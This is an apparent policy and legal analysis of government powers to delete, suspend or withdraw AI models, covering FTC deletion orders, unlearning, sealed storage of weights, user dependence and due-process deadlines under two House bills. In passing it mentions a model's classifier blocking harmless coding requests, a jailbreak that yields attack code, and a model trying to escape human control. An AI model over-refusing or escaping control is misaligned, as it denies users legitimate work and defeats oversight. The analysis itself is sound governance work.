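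The developer should have to list all of these before it deletes anything. Otherwise inspectors have nothing to compare its final report with.

### Four FTC orders

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. It found that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had deceived Facebook users whose data the firm collected through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* required the firm to destroy the data and any work product that came from it even in part, "including any algorithms or equations". The firm had 10 days from the order's effective date to do this and 30 days to confirm it under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by then and didn't contest the case, so the order shows little about how a company still in business would respond.

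Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, was still in business. According to the privacy group EPIC (2021), the FTC alleged that the company had promised to use facial recognition only if users turned it on, but ran it automatically for everyone outside Illinois, Texas and Washington State. It also allegedly kept photos from closed accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy those photos and 90 days to destroy the numerical face descriptions it had made without consent, along with any model it had developed wholly or partly with users' biometric data. Everalbum had to swear to each deletion separately.

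In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million to settle allegations that its Kurbo program had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental notice and consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the deletion clause, which again covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. WW had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm under oath that it had done so. The FTC said WW could keep data for which it had since obtained a parent's consent.

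The Rite Aid case extended deletion to other companies. In December 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain of using facial recognition unfairly in its stores. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the photos and videos, and any models derived from them, and to confirm this under oath. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to tell every outside recipient except government bodies to do the same, and demand written confirmation. It had to forward the replies to the FTC, but a recipient that ignored Rite Aid's letter might not have broken any order.

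Rite Aid also had to stop using facial recognition in its stores for five years. That ban probably mattered more than the deletion, because without it Rite Aid could have bought another system.

### Why the FTC's wording doesn't suit a dangerous model

All four orders identify a model by the data that went into it, which makes sense when the data is the problem. But a model that is dangerously good at hacking may have learned from lawfully obtained code and textbooks, and an order to destroy everything derived from unlawful data would not cover it. The FTC would also struggle to bring such a case, since it needs an unfair or deceptive practice and a developer can build a dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

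The same wording could also require a company to delete a harmless model. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deletion of the whole model, even if the item added nothing to the model's value and the company didn't know it was there. FTC officials have compared model deletion to disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up its unlawful profits. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement must be proportionate to those profits and requires proof that the wrongdoing caused them.

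This criticism matters much more for a frontier model than for a face-matching program. If a developer could lose its main product over one unlawfully copied book, any author could turn a small claim into a threat to the whole company. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's cases were plausibly proportionate, and proposes that courts weigh how culpable the company was, whom deletion would hurt and whether a narrower remedy would work. The same test would suit dangerous models, except that culpability should count for less, because a model that can help someone make a deadly virus is just as dangerous if its developer was careful.

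### Checking that the files are gone

The FTC relies heavily on sworn statements. These deter an executive who knows about a hidden copy from denying it, since lying would be perjury, but they don't help find a backup that everyone has forgotten. The Everalbum order let the FTC demand records at 10 days' notice and interview any employee who consented, but it didn't require an outside technician to search the company's storage.

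Courts may come to expect more than an executive's word that a model has been deleted. In August, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that in trade-secret cases involving AI, a layperson's unsupported assurance of technical compliance may not be enough. It advised companies to consider hiring experts to verify and document compliance. It also warned that a court may hold a company responsible for AI agents that keep using forbidden information in the background. The equivalent after a deletion order would be a scheduled job that restores the weights from a backup without anyone noticing.

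Experts could compare the developer's list of copies with its storage bills and access logs, search for the weights' fingerprints, and try to restore the model from each backup system. But they couldn't prove that no copy was left. A shutdown is easier to check because a model in use needs chips and produces traffic, whereas a stolen copy of even a very large model can be kept offline on one drive.

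### What the FTC and the courts have done since

The FTC has become less inclined to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion. Neither did its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition.

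According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai deleted the data anyway, 3 million photos in all, and certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, the congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It didn't tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Clarifai may have had little use for those models by then, twelve years after it received the photos.

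Older orders may also be changed or cancelled. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* describes the December 2025 cancellation of an order against an AI writing service. That order didn't involve deletion, but a company under a deletion order could now ask for similar treatment.

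When Wilf-Townsend's article came out in 2025, no court had ruled on whether model deletion was a proper remedy. Judges had approved settlements that included it, but in those cases neither side was arguing against it. Copyright cases have come closest to testing the question:

- In March 2025, a federal judge in California refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic. Li, in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, attributes this partly to the vagueness and breadth of what the publishers wanted.
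- In July 2026, another judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The Authors Guild says Anthropic must destroy the pirated books it downloaded and all copies of those files. It does not have to destroy a model on account of them, and it says that none of its commercially released language models trained on them. Several appeals are pending, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).
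- In Germany, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorized. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court treated lyrics stored in a model's parameters as copies. The music rights group GEMA won an injunction, disclosure and damages, though the ruling wasn't yet final.

The Munich reasoning could eventually support deletion, because a court that considers the weights an unlawful copy has a reason to order them destroyed. But GEMA's later case against the music generator Suno again sought an injunction, information and damages, according to Conventus Law. American plaintiffs also tend to get narrower relief. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) expects them to win orders to preserve evidence more easily than broad orders to stop training.

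### Retraining and unlearning

A developer may be able to remove the problem and keep the rest of the model. The most reliable way is to train a new model from scratch without the offending data. The new model can't have memorized a document it wasn't trained on, though it may learn the same facts from other documents. Retraining costs roughly as much as the original training, and it only works if the developer knows which data to leave out. One company's photos are easy to identify, but the data that teaches a model to hack is hard to separate from the rest because hacking draws on much of what makes a model good at programming.

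Machine unlearning takes less computation than retraining a model without the unwanted data. The developer changes the existing weights, usually with a short round of extra training that penalizes the model for producing the unwanted material and rewards it for performing normally on everything else. The result should behave like a model that never had the data, but checking this directly requires training such a model, which the developer wanted to avoid.

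An ordinary test can make unlearning look more effective than it is. For example, a model might score 70% on four-choice questions about dangerous biology before unlearning and 26% afterward, about what it would get by guessing. Suppose a tester then trains it briefly on a few related documents that don't contain the answers, and its score rises to 62%. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the model can't have learned the answers from those documents. Researchers have repeatedly restored supposedly removed knowledge this way, and sometimes just by compressing the model. Inspectors should therefore test an unlearned model after someone has tried hard to restore the knowledge.

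Li argues that unlearning faces legal obstacles as a copyright remedy, such as defining what a developer must remove, rather than technical ones. That may be right for song lyrics, where it is enough that ordinary users can't get them out of the model, but it is too optimistic for weapons knowledge. Unlearning could still be useful on a hosted model, whose users can't retrain the weights unless the developer offers that as a service, but someone who stole the weights could probably undo it.

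### What deletion can't erase

After a developer deletes a model, its staff will still remember which designs worked, how they mixed the training data and which expensive experiments failed. Everalbum had already closed its app when the FTC acted, but it continued as Paravision, a facial recognition company. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* notes that the order imposed reporting duties for 20 years, but the order did not stop the company from training new models on photos it had permission to use.

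Rebuilding also gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, so this example starts at $100 million. If the cost of matching a model falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it is $100 million divided by *r* to the power *t*. The table shows this cost for two assumed rates.

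| Years after deletion | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $0.5 million |

A group with $1 million to spend on computing could rebuild the model after about 4.2 years at the slower rate of progress and 2.6 years at the faster one. These figures leave out salaries and data, so the real wait would be longer. If the original developer's know-how halves the cost, it could rebuild the model seven to eight months sooner at the slower rate.

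Falling costs also create a loophole in the bill. A year after a model is deleted, rebuilding one with the same dangerous ability would cost well under $100 million, so the bill would not cover the new model. The Department of Homeland Security could close the loophole when it revises the definitions each year, but it would have to keep lowering the cost threshold.

A deletion order should therefore also forbid the developer from training a replacement that reaches a stated score on a named test of the dangerous ability. This would work like Rite Aid's five-year ban. The order wouldn't bind other developers, so deletion mainly delays the arrival of another model with that ability.

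### Keeping the evidence

Deleting the weights can also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Investigators may need to run the model again to find out whether it or a human user caused an incident, and to see whether other models share the fault. The developer may also need the model to show that officials were mistaken. If a court later agrees with the developer, nobody can give the model back, and the government may face a claim for compensation.

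The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify how long a company would have to keep the weights it preserves after an order. When material had to be both deleted and preserved, the FTC let companies postpone deletion. Cambridge Analytica could wait while a government agency needed the material, and if Britain's data protection regulator had it, the company's 10-day deadline would start only when the regulator gave it back. Everalbum could keep whatever the law required as evidence, but it had to describe what it was keeping and name the legal duty. Once that duty ended, it had 30 days to swear that it had deleted the material.

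Those exceptions are reasonable for old photos. Leaving a dangerous model with its developer is riskier, because the company could use it secretly or someone could steal it. The bill would leave the weights with the company throughout.

Sealed storage with an outside custodian would be safer. The developer would encrypt one complete copy, hand it over on a drive with no network connection, and delete the rest. A court could have the key split among the developer, the regulator and an independent custodian, so that any two of them could unlock the weights together but none could alone. Investigators would run the model only on isolated machines, with a record of every session.

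The sealed copy would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and a government might be tempted to use a powerful hacking model itself. Under the scheme above, the regulator would need only one accomplice to open the copy. Requiring a judge's approval for each opening would help, as would setting a date for deciding whether to destroy the copy. But deletion can't be undone, so officials should normally seal the weights first and destroy them only after the investigation and any appeals are over.

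## Dependence on a model as a barrier to withdrawing it

A government can get a hosted model shut off within hours, but doing so becomes more disruptive as people build their work around the model. So far, most people who lost a model have switched to another with little trouble. Switching has been much harder for organizations that had built a model into secure systems and for users who were attached to a specific model.

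### How dependence builds

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to a rival in minutes, though they may lose their saved conversations. Switching takes more work for a company whose software sends requests to a model. Its code names the model and follows the provider's format, often in dozens of places, and the company has to rewrite any code that relies on features only that provider offers.

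Prompts are harder to move to another model than code is. Developers adjust a model's instructions over months until it stops making the mistakes that matter to them, and another model makes different mistakes. Small differences in error rates compound when an agent works through many steps. If one error ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of 20-step tasks, while a substitute that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes only 54%.

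Some organizations don't know that they depend on a model. A clinic might buy scheduling software from a company that rents its language features from a second company, which uses Claude. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's analysis published during the Fable suspension, warned that a supplier with no backup plan exposes its customers too. It advised companies to find out which models are in each tool they buy.

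### Why the threat to revoke gets weaker

Regulators often threaten to revoke a license to make a company fix something, and the threat works only if the company believes it. Suppose a fix would cost a developer $50 million and a suspension would cost it $200 million. The developer expects to save money by making the fix only if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 25%. That may be easy to believe when the model is new, but once hospitals and banks rely on it, the developer may put the chance at 10% and do nothing.

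A developer could protect itself from a shutdown by offering hospitals and government agencies cheap access to its model, so that withdrawing it would hurt the public as well as the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can in principle keep a nuclear plant running after revoking its license, but neither House bill would let officials do the same with a model.

A regulator can still make a smaller threat that it is willing to carry out. Banning new customers, for example, would hurt a growing developer without cutting off anyone who already depends on the model. But the ban would do little about a danger that existing users pose.

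### What Italy's ban on ChatGPT cost

The best-studied withdrawal is that of ChatGPT in Italy. On March 31, 2023, the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses until April 28. Other European countries kept the service, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbors.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used the code-sharing site GitHub. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Because releases are rare, this was a drop of only about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of these programmers' output showed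 no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers to compare the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to do productive work on GitHub in the first two days. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's errors had been slowing these programmers down, or that it had been distracting them.

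*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for beginners. The study followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and less experienced programmers lost the most. This longer study is probably the better guide, because it covers the whole ban instead of four days just before Easter. But because the studies disagree about whether beginners did better or worse, the effect was probably small.

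Italians also looked for ways around the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. Programmers could also legally keep using GitHub Copilot. These studies therefore measure the effects of a ban that people could get around and that covered only one four-month-old product. A VPN would not have helped anyone reach Fable in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched Fable off everywhere.

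Investors seem to have taken Italy's ChatGPT ban more seriously than programmers did. In the working paper *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with. After comparing them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, they found that shares in the more exposed companies did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies suffered more.

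The 9% figure is a poor measure of lost work. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, and the exposed companies' shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have been worrying about future European regulation. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't mention the share-price result. The paper found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate.

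### Outages and four days without AI

Accidental outages avoid one of these problems, because investors learn nothing from them about future regulation. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) examined ChatGPT outages during U.S. stock trading hours. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, there were eight major outages between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume was about 10% below its usual level. The decline appeared about 30 minutes into an outage and was larger for companies with fresh news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information and not to place trades.

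These results show that investors noticed the outages, but a two-hour drop in trading isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers also couldn't see what anyone was using ChatGPT for.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea stopped using all language models for four working days and kept diaries. Some postponed or abandoned tasks, accepted lower-quality writing or worked overtime. Some also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

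The study had only ten participants, six of them students, so it can't show how common these difficulties are. It may also understate dependence, because people who couldn't manage without AI had good reason not to volunteer. One participant said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. But this is the only one of these studies in which people lost every model at once, and their difficulties suggest that losing all models is much worse than losing one.

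### Fable's users moved on within a day

The June 2026 suspension came three days after Fable's launch. Forrester thought the loss probably did little damage to businesses, because most had not yet built Fable into their products. It warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable through Anthropic's coding tool with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. While Fable was available, 82% of the Fable users' proposed code changes listed it as the model that had helped. During the suspension, 75% listed Opus 4.8.

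Access to Fable raised the share of changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. The programmers proposed 4.8 changes a day before Fable's release and 5.0 during the suspension. In the two weeks after Fable returned, only 27% of their changes named it.

Hua's study is strong evidence that switching was easy for these users, but its measure could miss a loss of quality. About 93% of their changes were already being accepted before Fable came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers themselves had accepted 95% of the changes. The slow return also doesn't prove that people didn't value Fable, since it cost more to use and its new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests. Because the programmers had used Fable for only three days, the study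 provides little evidence about a model that a company has relied on for two years.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The U.S. military had relied on Claude for much longer. On February 15, 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening to drop Anthropic, an official admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult. The official said rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

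The government went ahead with the withdrawal, but its deadlines showed how hard this would be. According to Futurism's *Killer Claude*, President Trump told agencies in late February to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed them six months to phase it out. Fortune (2026) reported that on March 5 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk "effective immediately", a decision Anthropic is fighting in court. The military was then at war with Iran and using Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting system. McNamee reported in Capital Brief that defense technology companies were dropping Claude while the military continued to use it until a replacement was ready.

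In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). According to Scientific American, this is partly because technicians have to remove each connection to Claude separately, and a new model needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system. Operators who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes also have to learn to spot the new model's.

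Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10. The six months had run out by then. Michael said Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever company made it.

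A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, lists the substitutes as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

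Michael and Sankar both had reasons to say the switch had gone well. But the news reports that Toh and Mullins cite about the military's struggle to remove Claude date from March, so they don't contradict what the two men said in the fall. The switch probably did succeed, but it took about seven months. A regulator facing an urgent danger could not wait that long, and few hospitals or banks have the Pentagon's money and staff.

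### The revolt over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Some had built their writing routines around the older model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. He later called the sudden removal a mistake.

OpenAI tried again in 2026 and handled the withdrawal better. On January 29, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users protested again, but OpenAI didn't change its mind. The 0.1% figure understates users' attachment to the model, because by then GPT-4o was no longer the default and free users couldn't select it. Even so, six months with both models available had given most users time to switch.

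Many of these users could have done the same tasks with GPT-5, so a regulator that looked only for a technical substitute would have missed the problem. OpenAI had to make GPT-4o less sycophantic in April 2025. If officials ever withdraw a model because it encourages unhealthy attachment, the people they are trying to protect may object the most.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

Regulators and customers can do most of the work of reducing dependence before any emergency:

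1. **List the critical uses.** An organization should record which model each important system uses, who supplies it, and how soon harm would begin if it stopped. Forrester recommends asking suppliers for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside their products. The list goes out of date when a supplier changes models, so contracts should require suppliers to report changes.
2. **Test a substitute.** Running real tasks through a second model every few months shows whether the prompts still work. Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, recommends considering this kind of redundancy but warns that it may be costly and inefficient. If a backup costs $200,000 a year and prevents a $3 million loss, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of losing the main model is above about 7%. Sometimes the best substitute is a person, who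 will need practice too.
3. **Set notice periods.** Two weeks is enough for many users, and developers should give at least that when they retire a model for commercial reasons. In an emergency, notice also gives attackers time to use the model while they can, or to collect its answers for distillation.
4. **Exempt essential services.** Regulators should decide in advance which uses could qualify, because during a crisis every large customer will claim to be essential.
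5. **Shut down in phases.** The developer can cut off anonymous public accounts first, then businesses with tested substitutes, and essential services last.

Withdrawing a model in phases can greatly reduce the risk of giving notice. If the daily chance of a disaster is 1% and public accounts cause 90% of that risk, giving everyone 14 days' notice leaves about a 13% chance of disaster during that time. Cutting off the public immediately and giving only essential services 14 days reduces the chance to about 1.4%.

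The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses dependence on a model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, a company that received a shutdown order would have to tell operators and users how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its general rules. But the test for an order is whether it is proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The bill should also require officials to weigh the order's effects on users such as hospitals, which it currently doesn't.

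### A hospital, a bank and a casual user

If officials suspend a model because a new jailbreak lets people use it to write attack code, they might treat three of its users in different ways.

| | Hospital | Bank | Casual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations | Screens payments for fraud | Plans trips and talks through problems |
| Harm if it stops | Patients at risk within hours | Financial losses within a day | Inconvenience, sometimes distress |
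| Substitute | Pharmacists, but too few of them | A second model, tested last month | Another chatbot |
| Decision | Keep running for 14 days, with restrictions | Switch within 24 hours | Stop immediately |

The hospital's 14-day figure is based on its staffing. It handles 3,000 prescriptions a day, and without the model a pharmacist needs two extra minutes for each. That adds 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 shifts. The hospital can fill 5 of those shifts immediately and the other 8 within two weeks.

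The exemption covers only the hospital's prescription checker. If the hospital also uses the model to write advertisements, that use stops immediately. The checker accepts only prescriptions from the hospital's own software, so an outsider can't use it to ask for attack code. The bank gets a day to confirm that its backup is working, and holds unusually large payments for human review in the meantime. The casual user gets an explanation and a chance to download old conversations. Users in distress should also get the number of a helpline staffed by people.

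### When exemptions and substitutes fail

Exemptions keep a dangerous model running, and how serious that is depends on the danger. If the problem is misuse by the public, exempting a hospital with a locked-down system adds very little risk. If the model tries to escape human control, or spies are trying to steal its weights, one running copy may be enough for a disaster. In that case officials should refuse even the hospital's exemption, and the hospital would have to bring in emergency staff and postpone non-urgent operations.

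Exemptions also tend to last. A hospital with permission to keep using the old model has less reason to finish replacing it, and the developer has a reason to help it ask for more time. Each exemption should therefore name the system it covers, ban new uses, and end on a fixed date, as general sales of phenformin did. Regulators should also watch which organizations get exemptions. Large companies will usually have better lawyers to argue that they are essential, but the Italian share-price study suggests that small ones suffer more from a ban.

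A substitute may have the same flaw as the model it replaces, in which case switching keeps customers working but doesn't remove the danger. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable's rivals shared its flaw. Two models from the same developer are especially likely to share weaknesses, and officials could suspend both with one letter. Most of Hua's programmers moved from one Anthropic model to another, which was convenient but would not have helped if the government had acted against the whole company. A backup for an essential service should come from a different developer, and the service's owner should check that the backup isn't a modified version of the same model.

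Substitutes may also lack the capacity to take over. Suppose a suspended model handled 40 million requests an hour, and its rivals handle 60 million and could handle 15% more. They could take on 9 million of the displaced requests, less than a quarter. If everyone switches at once, a hospital's requests may wait behind millions from people planning trips, unless the hospital has paid for reserved capacity or regulators have arranged priority for essential services.

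The shortage is milder if the developer can run an older model on the chips that the suspension frees. An order against one model allows this, but closing the whole company doesn't, so officials who want to shut down a major developer should first find out how much spare capacity its rivals have.

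## Notice, hearings and court review

U.S. law normally lets a license holder see the case against it and respond before an agency takes the license away. In an emergency, officials can suspend the license first and hold the hearing later. The developer's protection then depends on how soon the hearing comes and whether a judge can overrule the officials before the suspension seriously harms the developer.

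### Notice before losing a license

Section 558(c) of title 5 is part of the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action. The agency must also give the holder a chance to show compliance with the law or to start complying.

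The agency can skip both steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A model that could help someone release a deadly virus would easily fit the safety exception. The exception removes only those two steps, so the agency still has to hold any hearing that another law requires.

Section 558(c) might not help the developer of an unlicensed model. The Administrative Procedure Act defines "license" broadly enough to include any form of agency permission, but Anthropic hadn't needed permission to release Fable. The FRONTIER Act would fill this gap with its own rule on notice. If the Secretary of Commerce decided there was no time for notice, the House text would require a written explanation with the order and a prompt chance for the developer to fix the problem afterward. The AI Kill Switch Act requires no notice before an order.

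### Weighing speed against mistakes

The Fifth Amendment sets a minimum that applies whatever a statute says, because the government may not take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Companies count as persons for this purpose. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability payments before giving him a full hearing. Courts still use that decision's three factors to judge how much process someone is due:

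- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards

A suspended developer has a strong private interest, since it may immediately lose its main product. The risk of a mistake is also high, because AI testing is new and officials may misread a result that the developer could quickly explain. But the government's interest can outweigh both if the model could cause harm before a hearing ends.

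As a rough example, suppose a suspension would last 18 days and cost the developer and its users $20 million a day, or $360 million in all. If a one-day hearing has a 10% chance of showing that the suspension would be a mistake, holding it first saves $36 million on average. But the disaster that the suspension is meant to prevent could happen during that day's delay. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, holding the hearing first is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster happening that day is below 3.6%. For a pandemic that kills a million people, with each death valued at $10 million, the limit is about 1 in 280,000.

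Judges don't calculate this way, and the 10% is a guess. But the example suggests that officials should usually hold a hearing before acting if the danger is to property, even if the hearing lasts only a day, and should act first if the danger is a pandemic. In June 2026, a one-day hearing might have given Anthropic time to show that rival models could find the same flaws.

Giving notice can be dangerous if the developer might use the time to do something irreversible. If officials want to stop a company from posting a model's weights and the company opposes any restriction, a day's warning would let it post them first. In 1974, the Supreme Court allowed Puerto Rico to seize a yacht without notice, partly because the owner could have moved or hidden it, and weights are much easier to move than a yacht.

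### How soon a hearing must follow

The Supreme Court's decision in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows what the government owes someone it has already suspended. New York officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court held that they didn't need to hold a full hearing first, because the test was good evidence and the trainer had been able to give investigators his side. But state law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing after the suspension, and it gave officials 30 days after a hearing to decide. The Court held that this violated due process, because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

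*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned a bank president whom federal regulators suspended after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to them. He was entitled by law to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a wait of up to 90 days was acceptable, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

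The FRONTIER Act's deadlines are well within those 90 days. Its weakness is that the Secretary could issue a provisional order with no technical assessment and no finding by anyone outside the government. A court might then insist on a faster hearing than the one in *Mallen*. An order based on a failed test from an independent laboratory would be much easier to defend, since the test would resemble the drug test in *Barchi*.

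### Day by day under the two bills

This table assumes that each side uses all the time it has, except that the developer applies on day 0 to have the FRONTIER Act order lifted.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues an order; the company can already go to court |
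| 2 | | Last day to ask DHS to reconsider |
| 7 | | If DHS hasn't answered, the request fails |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | |
| 14 | Commerce must answer the application to lift the order | |
| 40 | Commerce must have held the hearing and decided | |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless Commerce has replaced it with a final order that the developer can challenge in court | |
| 60 | | Last day to ask the D.C. Circuit for review |
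| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless Commerce renews it | The order continues, with no expiry date |

The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a proper hearing, but no court could review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the June suspension had been a provisional order, Anthropic could have requested a hearing on the first day, and the Secretary could have lifted the order on day 18, before the hearing. Without a final order, no court could ever have decided whether the suspension was lawful under the Act. The same would be true of a provisional order that lapsed after the full 45 days.

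The bill makes an exception to its ban on court review for claims that its emergency powers, or the Secretary's structure or authority under it, violate the Constitution. A developer could use this exception to challenge the ban itself. The exception less clearly covers a claim that the Secretary shut down a developer's model out of revenge, because that claim is about one order. Judges might read the exception broadly enough to include it, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to keep constitutional claims out of court.

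The sponsors reasonably worried that a judge with no technical training might switch a dangerous model back on after an afternoon's argument. A narrower rule would address this by giving a judge one week to decide only whether the Secretary had any credible technical evidence, and allowing the judge to pause the order if there was none.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but under federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." That standard is sensible for a 45-day order but too low for a suspension that lasts a year, and the bill provides a hearing only on the provisional order. The developer could challenge each 90-day renewal in court, but a judge could overturn it only if it was "arbitrary, capricious,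 an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges mostly ask whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether the decision was right.

The official who runs the hearing could also be someone the Secretary chose. An administrative law judge would be more independent, because an agency can't easily punish one for an unwelcome ruling.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies much less protection at the agency and more in court. The House text provides no hearing on an order and doesn't require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give the company its reasons, although DHS would have to report them to Congress. A company could ask DHS to reconsider, but the request wouldn't pause the order, and if DHS didn't respond within five days, the request would count as denied without explanation. The company could also petition the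 D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as soon as it received the order. The bill doesn't prevent that court from pausing an order.

### Asking for an order to be lifted

A developer that can't yet get a hearing may still persuade officials that the danger has passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift all or part of an order, so asking could be faster than waiting for a hearing. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a refusal.

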